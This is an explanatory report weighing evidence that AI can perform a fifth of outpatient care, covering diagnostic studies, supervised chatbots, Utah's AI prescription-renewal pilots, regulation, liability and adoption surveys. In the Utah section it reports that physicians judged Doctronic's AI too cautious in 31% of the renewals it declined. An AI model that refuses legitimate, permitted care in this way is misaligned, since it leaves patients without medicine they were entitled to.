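The most striking result on simulated cases comes from the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, debate them and choose the next test with its cost in mind. *Science* published the study on 22 October 2026, and Microsoft announced it that day in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

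*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier preprint about the same system, describes the test. It consists of 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, turned into step-by-step exercises in which a person or machine decides which questions to ask, which medical tests to order and when to settle on a diagnosis.

MAI-DxO got 83% of these cases right, according to the Korean news report *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). General physicians got 36% right with textbooks and internet searches, and 22% without them. On more typical cases from American emergency departments, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. Reuters, in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), described the tool as more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. On the emergency cases,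 it was 1.7 times as accurate.

The size of the gap depends on which doctors took the test and what they could use. In the 2025 preprint, experienced physicians scored 20%. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* compared that with 85.5% for the AI and noted that the physicians had worked without their usual tools. In the Science study, textbooks and a search engine cut the AI's lead from 61 points to 47. Specialists might have cut it further. 박 reported that the technology site TechCrunch objected to the use of internists and generalists, because specialists or a team would handle cases this hard in a real hospital.

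Few outpatient visits are like these cases. On the emergency cases, the doctors scored 11 points higher than on the hardest ones and the AI scored 3 points lower, so its lead shrank to 33 points. Doctors would presumably do better still on coughs, back pain and high blood pressure, which leaves AI less room to outscore them. That doesn't weaken McKinsey's estimate much, since AI only has to match doctors to perform their work.

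A Harvard study, also in Science, was closer to clinical practice because it used the records of 76 real emergency patients. OpenAI's o1 model gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it in 67% to 83% of cases, depending on how far the patient's care had progressed. According to Stanford HAI, the model beat two attending (senior) physicians at every stage. Fortune (2026) reported that two other attending physicians graded the answers without knowing which came from AI.

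The o1 model dates from 2024, and newer models would probably do better with the same records. But a nurse had already taken these patients' temperatures and a doctor had decided which complaints to record, so the study did not test whether a model could get the facts from a frightened or forgetful person. In *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), the medical reference service epocrates advised doctors to treat such models as an addition to their own judgment until researchers have tested them on patients in real time.

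Few studies of clinical AI have used real clinical data. Stanford HAI cites a review of more than 500 studies in which nearly half used exam-style questions and only 5% used real clinical data. The Digital Medicine Society's *From Benchmark to Bedside* (2026), background reading for a meeting hosted by the American Medical Association (AMA), also gives 5%, or about 26 of the 519 studies reviewed. The figures are so similar that they probably describe the same studies, which a JAMA review covered in 2024, so they shouldn't count as separate findings. The share using real data may have risen since then.

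The Digital Medicine Society also reports that models score lower as tests get closer to practice. Models that scored 84% to 90% on medical knowledge scored 45% to 69% on clinical decisions and 40% to 50% on patient safety. Newer models probably perform better than the ones tested. Still, an estimate that counted a task as "can perform" because a model had passed an exam on it would have included too many tasks.

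### Real patients, with a doctor watching

Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) is a language model system that interviews patients by text. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tried it with 100 adults at a large primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. Google's parent company paid for the study.

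Each patient had already booked an urgent visit and chatted with AMIE up to five days before it. AMIE asked about the symptoms, summarized what it had understood so the patient could correct it, and then listed possible diagnoses to discuss at the appointment. A physician watched every chat live through a shared screen and could stop it if someone was in danger, the patient became very distressed, AMIE's replies might cause harm, or the patient asked to stop. The clinician who later saw the patient received the transcript and a summary.

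The supervisors stopped none of the 100 chats but spoke up in three. One supervisor asked further questions to rule out an emergency, one explained when the patient should seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE for describing a past operation as upcoming.

Of the 100 patients, 98 attended their appointments. Eight weeks later, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's answers reviewed the records and settled on a final diagnosis for each patient. AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities included that diagnosis in 88 of the 98 cases (90%), and its first three included it in 73. Its top choice matched it in 55 (56%).

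The 90% is a fair measure of help to a doctor, who can use a list of seven possible diagnoses to decide what to examine. For a system working alone, 56% is a better measure, because the patient usually needs one treatment. Some wrong first guesses would do no harm, though, since many urgent complaints get better by themselves or have the same treatment as other conditions on the list.

Both percentages may be somewhat too high. No diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis in 52 of the 98 cases, so the reference answer was often the conclusion of the patient's own clinician. Many of those clinicians had read AMIE's list first, which would inflate its measured accuracy if the list swayed them. AMIE's accuracy was a little higher in these cases than in the 46 that a test confirmed, though not significantly so.

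Brodeur and colleagues also compared AMIE with the clinicians. Internists rated unlabeled diagnoses and treatment plans from both. Their ratings showed no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. The clinicians had a large advantage because they could examine the patient, open the medical record and read AMIE's chat, while AMIE had only the chat.

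A study of 98 patients can miss a moderate difference, so the lack of a significant one doesn't prove that the two are equal. Leaving the plans unlabeled also didn't fully blind the raters. They guessed which plan was AMIE's in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, so about 70% of their guesses were correct.

Zero stops in 100 chats is encouraging, but by a standard statistical rule it is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, doctors would feel obliged to stop nearly 5 million chats across the 160 million office visits in the earlier national illustration, though a stop does not mean a patient was injured.

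The patients were also easier than average to serve. Clinic staff had already redirected emergencies, and the study excluded patients who were pregnant, had a mental health complaint, did not speak English as their main language or had no computer. Participants were younger than the practice's usual urgent patients. The practice scheduled 1,452 urgent visits during the study, so the 100 completed chats equal about 7% of that number.

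AMIE took these patients' histories and suggested diagnoses, but it did not treat them. The researchers recorded its treatment plans for the comparison but did not show them to patients or clinicians. The arrangement used more physician time than an ordinary visit, because one physician watched the chat and a clinician then saw the patient. In the 44 surveys where clinicians had read the transcript, they called it helpful in 75% of cases and somewhat harmful in one case.

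Lighter supervision is possible. Brodeur and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from Alan Health whose replies a physician must rate within 15 minutes. They cite an evaluation that found it feasible and generally safe. The Digital Medicine Society reports that AI assistance in urgent care reduced diagnostic errors by 16% and treatment errors by 13%. These look like relative reductions, so if clinicians had made a diagnostic error in 20 of every 100 visits, they would make one in about 17 of every 100 with AI.

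The most ordinary task AI does under supervision is writing the visit note. AI scribes listen to the conversation and draft the note, and the doctor corrects it. According to Stanford HAI, 48 physicians in a study at Stanford Health Care reported saving a median of 20 minutes per half day of clinic. If a half day is four hours, that is about 8% of their time, or half of McKinsey's lower figure of 16%. The drafts can contain factual errors, so using them is safe only if the doctor reads them.

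### Care that nobody checks

AI already completes a few clinical steps alone. The Digital Medicine Society reports that autonomous screening tools have a sensitivity above 90% for eye diseases such as diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes that can lead to blindness. This means they detect more than 90 of every 100 people who have the disease.

This screening is outpatient care, but it involves one narrow decision about one kind of photograph. A person with a positive result still goes to an eye doctor for treatment. Software that passes this test can perform the screening, but an analyst who counted the whole eye appointment as care AI can perform would be counting too much.

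Fortune reported in May 2026 that an AI system in Utah prescribes medicine without a physician involved. Physicians have warned that this could endanger patients. The system shows that AI can prescribe autonomously, but Fortune gave no patient results to show whether it does so as safely as a doctor.

Open-ended advice is riskier than a renewal or a retinal photograph. On a benchmark called NOHARM, leading language models made between 11.8 and 14.6 severely harmful recommendations per 100 cases, Stanford HAI reports. About three-quarters of these were omissions, such as failing to recommend a critical test. The models dated from late 2025 or earlier, and doctors also forget tests, so the results don't show that a current model would be more dangerous than a doctor. But they suggest that a supervisor has to look for omissions, which are harder to spot than a wrong dose on the screen because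 she has to think through the case herself to notice that a test is missing.

### Choosing the cases

A clinic that let AI treat some patients alone would have to decide which ones. Suppose 200 of a clinic's 1,000 visits suit AI and the other 800 need a clinician. If a nurse, a questionnaire or another AI model sorts both kinds correctly 95% of the time, AI gets 190 of the suitable visits and 40 of the unsuitable ones. Of the 230 visits sent to AI, 40, or 17%, should have gone to a clinician.

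The sorting step makes only 50 mistakes in 1,000 visits, sending 10 suitable patients to a clinician and 40 unsuitable patients to AI. But more than one in six of the patients it sends to AI are unsuitable, because unsuitable visits outnumber suitable ones by four to one. If half of all visits suited AI, the same step would send it 475 suitable and 25 unsuitable patients, so only 5% would be unsuitable.

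The clinic can be stricter about whom it sends to AI, at a price.

| Right on suitable visits | Right on unsuitable visits | Suitable visits sent to AI | Unsuitable visits sent to AI | AI's share of all visits | AI's patients who should have seen a clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 190 | 40 | 23% | 17% |
| 99% | 99% | 198 | 8 | 21% | 4% |
| 80% | 99% | 160 | 8 | 17% | 5% |

The last row shows a cautious clinic that sends patients to a clinician whenever there is doubt. This protects patients almost as well as near-perfect sorting would, but AI's share falls to 17%. The AI is equally good in every row, so differences in sorting alone can change its share by about the gap between McKinsey's 16% and 22%.

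Sorting patients by their stated reason for a visit will always miss some. In the AMIE study, staff had screened everyone beforehand, yet 2 of the 114 people who started a chat had a concern that the study excluded, one about pregnancy and one about mental health. Both had given the clinic a different reason when booking from the one they really wanted to discuss.

In both cases the mismatch came out during the chat, so the chat can serve as another round of screening. If the AI in the first row identified 30 of its 40 unsuitable patients and handed them to a clinician, it would have 200 patients left, of whom 10 (5%) were unsuitable. An AI system's ability to identify when to hand over a patient may therefore matter as much as its skill at diagnosis. The AMIE study couldn't test this ability where a mistake would be most dangerous, because none of its patients needed to go to an emergency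 department.

### The argument for leaving the doctor out

So far a supervising doctor has looked like a safeguard. Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues dispute this in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion article published in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026. Ezekiel Emanuel is a physician and health policy scholar at the University of Pennsylvania and a former White House adviser.

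They argue that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five tasks: getting relevant information from the patient, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen as AI improves and doctors who rely on it get out of practice. They also say that once AI alone is consistently better than a doctor alone, it is better than the two together, because the doctor will sometimes overrule a correct answer. They predict that autonomous AI will likely be ready for such tasks "in some, maybe many, workflows by 2030". Emanuel and Baker-Butler made the case to a wider audience in STAT, a health news site, with *Autonomous AI will beat AI-assisted physicians at some medical tasks by 2030* (2026).

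The claim about overruling is easy to check with arithmetic. Let *e* be the share of cases AI gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors the doctor corrects, and *w* the share of correct answers the doctor wrongly changes. Then:

errors with a doctor = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Suppose the doctor corrects half of AI's errors and changes 1% of its correct answers to wrong ones. If AI gets 1,000 of 10,000 cases wrong, the doctor fixes 500 errors and introduces 90, which reduces the total to 590. Emanuel gave Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) the example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time, which means it gets 10 of 10,000 cases wrong. The doctor would fix 5 of those errors and introduce about 100, raising the total from 10 to about 105. At these rates, supervision reduces errors only if AI's error rate is above about 2%.

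The logic is therefore sound, and the dispute is about the numbers. MAI-DxO was wrong on 20% of Microsoft's emergency cases. A doctor who corrected only a quarter of those errors would improve the overall result as long as she changed no more than about 6% of its correct answers to wrong ones. Routine visits are easier, and AI's error rate may already be below 2% on some of them, such as renewing a long-standing prescription. So Emanuel and his co-authors could be right about renewals well before they are right about new and puzzling symptoms.

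Some evidence suggests that adding a doctor does not improve on AI alone. In the Harvard study's management cases, which test what to do next for a patient, physicians who could use the older GPT-4 model scored 41%, and GPT-4 alone scored 42%. OpenAI's o1-preview alone scored 86%, compared with 34% for physicians with conventional resources. But there were only five such cases, so one unusual case could change the results considerably. The Digital Medicine Society says that AI assistance makes some clinicians more accurate and others less, and that nobody can reliably predict which.

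John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Axios that physicians have to stay in the loop (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). He asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in the emergency room. Many people wouldn't, but their reluctance is weak evidence of whether a doctor or a model would treat them better, and chest pain is a poor test of a claim that covers only some workflows.

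Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, gives a stronger reply in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*. He urges caution because of medicine's long experience with quality improvement. He cites Avedis Donabedian, who divided the quality of care into structure (such as staff and equipment), process (what clinicians do) and outcomes (what happens to patients' health).

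All five tasks that Emanuel and his co-authors list are processes rather than health outcomes. A model can choose the blood pressure tablet that the guideline recommends, but the patient may not take it. If she would have taken it because a doctor she has known for ten years asked her to, then the better prescription led to worse care. A model could also lead to better care, since it can answer her worries about side effects at midnight, when a doctor can't. Scores on the five tasks don't show which effect is larger.

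The arithmetic also treats supervision as fixed, but a clinic could choose something between full review by a doctor and none. It could forbid doctors to overrule AI on decisions that doctors usually make worse, and have them check only for a few dangerous mistakes, such as prescribing a drug the patient is allergic to. That would lower *w* without lowering *c* by much.

Two of the four authors also have a financial interest. According to epocrates, one runs an AI clinic company and another has invested in both that company and OpenAI. That is a reason to want evidence from someone else, though it doesn't make their argument wrong. Much the same caution applies to McKinsey.

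### Health outcomes

The best results on patients' health come from hospital wards. At UC San Diego Health, a system that watches for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, was associated with a 17% fall in sepsis deaths across 6,217 admissions. Stanford HAI puts the absolute drop at 1.9 percentage points, so the death rate fell from about 11% to about 9%. Thirteen Cleveland Clinic hospitals reported an 18.7% relative fall with a different system. Both systems alerted hospital staff, who then treated the patients. None of this is outpatient care, so it can't directly support McKinsey's figure.

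The outpatient evidence is thinner. In a randomized trial of 150 people with diabetes, 71% of those using a "digital twin", a computer model of the patient's metabolism that updates with new readings, reached a healthy blood sugar level within a year while taking less medication. Although this is a health outcome, it is hard to say how much the AI contributed, because Stanford HAI gives no figure for the comparison group and the trial tested the company's whole program. The trial also did not test AI as a replacement for the patients' doctors.

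Other trials did not measure health directly. MASAI, a randomized trial of AI-assisted mammography, measured how accurate the screening was. The NOTIFY trials tested whether doctors prescribed more cholesterol medication when told about signs of heart disease that AI had spotted on routine scans. These results give good reason to expect healthier patients, but they do not include heart attacks or deaths.

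EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) pointed out that the MAI-DxO study has no patient outcomes because its patients were simulated. Microsoft has arranged to study the system with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, the Boston hospital whose primary care practice tested AMIE. The AMIE study followed its patients for eight weeks to determine what had been wrong with them. It had no comparison group of similar patients who didn't chat with AMIE, so it couldn't show whether AMIE made anyone better or worse.

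### A fifth of outpatient care

Performing care normally means more than reasoning about a written case, which is only part of a visit. If McKinsey meant only that AI can match clinicians' reasoning on written cases, its estimate of about a fifth of outpatient care is easy to believe and may be too low. Models beat doctors on hard written cases, so they should be able to handle routine ones.

If McKinsey meant supervised work and counted tasks or hours, the estimate is plausible. AI scribes alone may save a doctor about 8% of her clinic time, and a model that also took histories, as AMIE did, and drafted replies to patients could well save 16% or more in total. The evidence for each use comes from small or selective studies, and the total is a judgment, since no trial has tested the uses together. It also assumes far less supervision than AMIE had, because a doctor who watches every chat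 saves no time.

The evidence doesn't show that AI can handle a fifth of visits from start to finish with no clinician checking its work. Autonomous AI has good results on narrow steps such as eye screening, but these make up a small part of outpatient care, and the sorting problem would put some patients at risk even if the AI made no mistakes on suitable cases. The trials described here cover far too little care to support the larger claim of equal health outcomes across a fifth of it. Emanuel and his co-authors, who want doctors to prepare for autonomous AI, expect it to be ready for some workflows by 2030. If McKinsey meant autonomous care, it was claiming for 2026 roughly what they predict by 2030.

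## What separates capability from care delivered

Even if an AI model can renew a prescription as well as a doctor, a patient may not be able to use it. The law has to allow it, someone has to take responsibility for its mistakes, and someone has to pay. The model also needs the patient's medical records, and she has to be willing to rely on it. McKinsey's phrase "already can perform" refers only to the model's ability.

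Many of the examples below come from Utah, which in January 2026 became the first state to start a program in which AI renews prescriptions.

### Permission to practice

State and federal laws allow only licensed professionals to prescribe, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Utah has an office that can temporarily waive state rules for companies testing AI. The office promised not to enforce the state's unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic, one such company, if it kept to a contract on safety and privacy, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The agreement lasts 12 months (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026).

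To renew a prescription through Doctronic, a patient confirms her identity on the company's website and answers a chatbot's questions about her health. The chatbot checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription, then either renews it or passes her to one of the company's doctors. It can renew about 190 common drugs for chronic conditions, but it can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

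Under the plan for Doctronic, doctors check every renewal at first and only a sample later. Tanner (2026) reported in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* on 4 November that a licensed practitioner was still authorizing every request, so Doctronic's care was still supervised ten months after it started. In May, Fortune described a Utah system that prescribes without a physician. If it meant Doctronic, that description was premature.

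Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the company's results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and 97% of the recommended renewals had approval from at least one physician. That figure is generous because a second review can only raise it. Physicians also thought the AI was too cautious in 31% of the cases it declined to renew, or about 9 in every 100 requests.

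Utah set a stricter test for Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. According to a fact sheet from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the AI passes the first stage only if doctors agree with more than 98% of its first 250 decisions, which allows at most four disagreements. Doctors then review the next 1,000 decisions after the fact, and the required agreement rises to more than 99%.

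Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would fail that test, but a second doctor might fail it too. According to slides from the State of Utah, clinicians agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as they agreed with each other. If two doctors disagree about 9% of renewals, even a perfect model couldn't agree with one of them 98% of the time. Legion's narrower list of drugs may produce fewer disagreements, but if it doesn't, its doctors could be checking every renewal for a long time.

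In October, Utah went further and allowed an AI from the company Nolla Health to issue new prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. Doctors must approve the first 100 prescriptions in advance, review the next 400 weekly after the AI has sent them to pharmacies, and later review at least 10% each month, although the headline of TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) says "without direct human oversight". The AI can choose from eight topical treatments. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists a fourth pilot, by August AI, and reports that the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health have signed on to the experiment.

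Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter dated 20 April about the Doctronic program, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They wanted the state to suspend the program. The board's chair said he and his colleagues had learned of it from the news. The state kept the program going and set up a joint working group with the board.

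Texas and Wyoming also waive rules for AI companies, and lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services. Tanner cites the consultancy Manatt Health, which counted more than 280 state bills on AI in healthcare in the first half of 2026. By the end of July, 33 had become law in 22 states. A company with permission in Utah therefore can't assume it may offer the same service elsewhere.

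### Federal rules for medical software

States license doctors, while the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Under a 2016 law, software that only advises a clinician can be exempt from the FDA's device rules if the clinician can independently check the basis for its advice. Software that acts on its own doesn't qualify.

Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. They wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether they had asked the FDA for permission, and some experts think the product falls under the FDA's authority. The agency has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026).

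In August, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI. Horowitz (2026), in *States are writing their own playbook*, describes a risk-based approach that would consider how autonomously a tool works and how likely it is to make errors, with the most attention going to tools that take clinical action. The health lawyer Randi Seigel believes the agency may eventually weigh in more heavily on generative AI. The discussion paper sets no rules, and Horowitz considers it too early to know what they will be.

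In 2018 the FDA authorized an autonomous AI system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, after a clinical trial of that one task. A trial is much harder to design for a language model that might discuss anything from a rash to chest pain, so the same route to authorization may not suit the broader care that McKinsey's estimate could include.

### Liability and payment

If a doctor carelessly renews the wrong drug and harms a patient, the patient can sue the doctor for malpractice. It is less clear whom the patient can sue if AI makes the mistake. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the health law scholar Michelle Mello explains that courts haven't settled the question, mostly because nobody has brought it before them.

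Utah's waivers protect a company from action by the licensing authorities, but they don't settle malpractice liability. The Legion agreement leaves patients free to sue. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI, but its terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited each claim to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater.

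In its *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed that Doctronic delete the malpractice clause and lift the limit for renewals under the pilot. The office reasoned that the company was in effect exercising clinical judgment and should therefore face the same kind of liability as a doctor. The state's later slides list clearer liability terms among the improvements to the pilot.

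This uncertainty gives clinics a reason to keep having a doctor sign off on AI's work, even if she rarely changes it. Her signature makes it clearer who is responsible, and her insurer already knows how to price that risk.

Payment creates a similar incentive. American insurers mostly pay for services that a clinician provides or supervises, so a clinic that lets AI handle a visit alone may have nothing to bill. Medicare's payment for autonomous retinal screening is one exception. The Utah companies charge patients directly. Doctronic charges $4 a renewal, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, and Nolla's app costs $4.99 a month.

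AI could deliver a lot of care at these prices without accounting for much spending. At $4 each, 160 million renewals would cost $640 million, less than 0.1% of the $978 billion Americans spent on physician and clinical services in 2023.

Medicare, the federal insurance program for older and disabled people, is testing another payment model, called ACCESS. It pays organizations to manage chronic conditions using technology and ties part of the payment to patients' results. Counsel Health (2026), an AI-based primary care company, announced in September that it would join. It plans to start in early 2027, with no out-of-pocket cost to eligible patients.

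### Records, consent and trust

The pharmacy database that Doctronic uses shows which drugs a patient has collected. It doesn't reliably show her last kidney test, her blood pressure or a hospital's instruction to stop taking a drug. Even a model that interprets kidney tests perfectly can't use that ability to help her without her test result.

Most American doctors keep electronic records, but those records often don't reach other clinics. Utah officials considered requiring Doctronic to obtain a patient's record, or have the patient speak to a doctor, before renewing a prescription. They decided against it partly because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and the requirement could exclude the people with the most to gain. They instead recommended that Doctronic offer to fetch the record or arrange a free telehealth appointment, and note the reason if the patient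 refuses.

The proposal sets firmer conditions for riskier drugs. Before each renewal of the blood thinner apixaban, for example, the chatbot would ask about bleeding, new medicines and planned operations. The patient would also have to see a physician at about 90 days and have current lab results on file. AI could handle most of those renewals, but only for patients who also receive care from clinicians.

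Rules on consent vary by state too. Horowitz reports that states are setting different rules for chatbot disclosures, AI scribes and mental health. When generative AI writes a message about a patient's health, California requires the clinic to say so and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed provider has reviewed the message. In Utah, Legion's AI must transfer patients to a human if they ask.

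It is harder to tell how many patients would trust AI with their care. Doctronic's co-chief executive, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use is "off the charts", but repeat users are people who chose to try a chatbot and liked it. The company's data doesn't include patients who would never use one, and they presumably account for some of the visits in McKinsey's 16% to 22%.

### Whether the rules hold back useful care

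In December 2025, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) asked the public how changes to regulation, payment and research funding could speed up the use of AI in clinical care. Its research agency ARPA-H has since started a program to build AI agents for managing heart disease.

There is a serious case for moving faster. Utah's officials cite research linking about 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their medication as prescribed. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting prescriptions. If the same share applied to the deaths, it would account for 37,500 a year. Faster renewals through AI wouldn't prevent all of them, because Pavelle's 30% includes people who can't afford their medicine.

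Ordinary care is also less careful than critics of AI sometimes assume. According to the Utah memorandum, clinicians covering for a colleague often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review. Pharmacists in most states can give emergency refills based only on a patient's pharmacy history. If AI has to meet a standard these clinicians and pharmacists don't meet, patients could go without a service that is no worse than what they have now.

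The medical board was stricter, arguing in its April letter that a renewal requires a new clinical assessment of the patient. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, gave Tanner the example of a lab result that should lead a doctor to change or stop a drug. The consumer group Public Citizen objected in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that people review every case at the start of such pilots and then only occasionally. Mello thinks most drugs in the Doctronic pilot are low risk but warns that permission for one use of AI can quickly lead to permission for many.

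The early safety record is reassuring but short. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious incidents. Doctronic rated its disagreements with doctors as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible vulnerabilities, though the state thought its safeguards would protect typical users.

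Small pilots can't rule out rare harm. If doctors check 250 renewals and find no dangerous errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. After 1,250 renewals with no dangerous errors, it could still be as high as about 0.24%, or 2,400 dangerous renewals per million. This risk matters more for a blood thinner than for an acne cream with mild side effects.

For routine renewals of low-risk drugs, the argument for loosening the rules is fairly strong, and Utah's approach seems sensible. Patients can already use the service while doctors check it, so the main drawbacks of caution are some delay and the doctors' time. Caution also delays evidence of benefit, because the state has scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. For new symptoms, the rules hold back unsupervised AI care, but a missed diagnosis can do much more damage, and the limited evidence so far hasn't shown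 that such care is safe.

### What the adoption surveys count

In surveys from 2025 and 2026, figures for AI use in healthcare range from 2% to 81%. The highest comes from an American Medical Association (AMA) survey covered in EMARKETER's *81% of doctors report AI use, but 'deskilling' is a top concern*. The lowest comes from the consulting firm KPMG, whose results ICT&health (2026) reported in November in *KPMG: Only 2% of healthcare organisations have scaled AI*. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) covers a survey by Doximity, a professional network for doctors. The table also includes McKinsey's survey, which Open Minds summarized.

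| Survey | Date | Who answered | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMA | February 2026 | Nearly 1,700 clinicians | Physicians who say their organization uses AI | 81% |
| AMA | February 2026 | Same | Physicians who report at least one known use | 72% |
| McKinsey | Late 2025 | Healthcare organizations | Organizations that have implemented generative AI | 50% |
| KPMG | Published 2026 | 100 healthcare CEOs in a study of 12 markets | Organizations with AI fully scaled across core work | 2% |
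| Doximity | Published November 2026 | Physicians | Physicians who use AI daily | More than half |

EMARKETER's headline says that 81% of doctors report AI use, but its article says that 81% work for organizations that use AI. A surgeon who doesn't use AI could still be counted in the second group if the hospital uses it only for billing. EMARKETER doesn't quote the AMA's question, so it is unclear whether doctors were asked about their own use or their organization's.

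Open Minds' summary of McKinsey's survey has a similar problem. Its headline says half of organizations have implemented generative AI "tools", but its text calls them "agents", which is a much stronger claim. McKinsey's separate figure for agents was 19%, which suggests that the headline is right.

KPMG's 2% represents two of 100 chief executives, and a different hundred could easily have given 0% or 5%. The category is also strict, since it requires measurable benefits across an organization's core work. Another 5% had built AI into digital and virtual care, 52% used it in several areas, and 41% were experimenting with it or using it selectively. KPMG's results are therefore compatible with the much higher figures from the other surveys.

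Doctors' use of AI is growing. In the AMA survey, the share with at least one known use rose from 38% in 2023 to 72% in 2026, and the average number of uses per physician rose from 1.1 to 2.3. The most common use was summarizing medical research and standards of care, at 39%. That can improve a doctor's decisions, but the doctor still provides the care.

Like McKinsey's 50%, the other survey results count people or organizations, so they can't be compared with the 16% to 22%. The same survey result can reflect very different time savings. Suppose 55% of doctors use AI every day. If each of them asks it one question that saves two minutes in an eight-hour day, AI saves about 0.2% of all doctors' time, including those who don't use it. If each uses an AI scribe that saves 8% of her time, roughly the saving in the Stanford study, the total is about 4%.

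Comparing AI's use with its potential would require counting the visits, hours or prescriptions it handled and recording whether a clinician checked them. The numbers for autonomous prescribing are probably tiny. The stages in which doctors must review every prescription from Legion and Nolla cover 1,750 prescriptions in total. By comparison, 16% of office visits was 160 million a year in the earlier illustration.

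### Oura's bet on Counsel Health

Some companies are spending as though that gap will close. Oura, which makes health-tracking rings, announced on 10 November that it would buy Counsel Health for $625 million in cash (Reuter, 2026, *Oura makes bet on AI in healthcare with $625M Counsel Health buy*). Counsel's users describe their symptoms to an AI chatbot and can add a human physician to the conversation. Oura wants to combine this service with the readings from its rings.

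A ring could supply some of the information a chatbot lacks. If a patient says she feels tired, a month of sleep and heart-rate data might help explain why. The ring can't replace a blood test or the notes from her last hospital stay, so Counsel will still need access to ordinary medical records to do much of what a family doctor does.

The price is high for a young company. AiSeek's *Oura agrees to acquire Counsel Health* (2026), an automated news summary, reports that Counsel has 70 employees and had raised $36 million. Oura will pay about 17 times that amount. The companies expect to complete the deal before the end of 2027. Oura is evidently paying for expected growth, and the price is weak evidence of how much care Counsel's AI provides today.

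Counsel's service also depends on doctors. The chatbot talks to the patient first, and a clinician can then diagnose and treat the patient by telehealth. This avoids several of the obstacles Doctronic faced, because a licensed person writes the prescription and takes responsibility for it. It could still change primary care a great deal if each doctor can look after many more patients. Doctronic's other co-chief executive, Adam Oskowitz, expects AI to let doctors manage thousands more. If he is right, AI could do a large share of outpatient work even if doctors still write nearly every prescription.

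## The figure in the dispute between Kennedy and the physician groups

Kennedy said on 29 September 2026 that AI can give a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". He was on stage with Vice President JD Vance at a Washington summit of Make America Healthy Again (MAHA), the political movement he leads. According to Defend Public Health's *Whopper of the Week* (2026), a commentary critical of Kennedy, he argued that a patient's record may be a thousand pages long, and that AI can review it but a doctor with six minutes for the visit can't.

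Kennedy also described a meeting with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. According to Littrell (2026), in *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*, Kennedy said Altman had told him that doctors who make a diagnosis or write a prescription "without at least checking AI" are now committing malpractice. This is Kennedy's account of a private conversation, but Felipe Millon, who leads OpenAI's government sales division, had said much the same publicly earlier at the summit: "It is medical malpractice not to get a second opinion from AI today."

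Six physician groups responded with a joint statement. The American College of Physicians' *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence* (2026) lists the signatories as the American Medical Association (AMA), the college itself, the American College of Surgeons, the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists, the American Academy of Family Physicians and the American Academy of Pediatrics. The copy on the college's website is dated 1 October, while Littrell gives 30 September. The college may have posted its copy a day late.

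The groups objected to claims that AI is inherently better informed than physicians, and to suggestions that nobody should trust a physician's decision unless she has consulted AI first. They wrote that such claims "diminish physician expertise and risk undermining patients' trust". They didn't name anyone, but the two claims closely match Kennedy's remark and the one he attributed to Altman. The groups also wrote that AI has "tremendous potential" and that patient safety, physicians' expertise and "the humanity of clinical practice" must guide its use.

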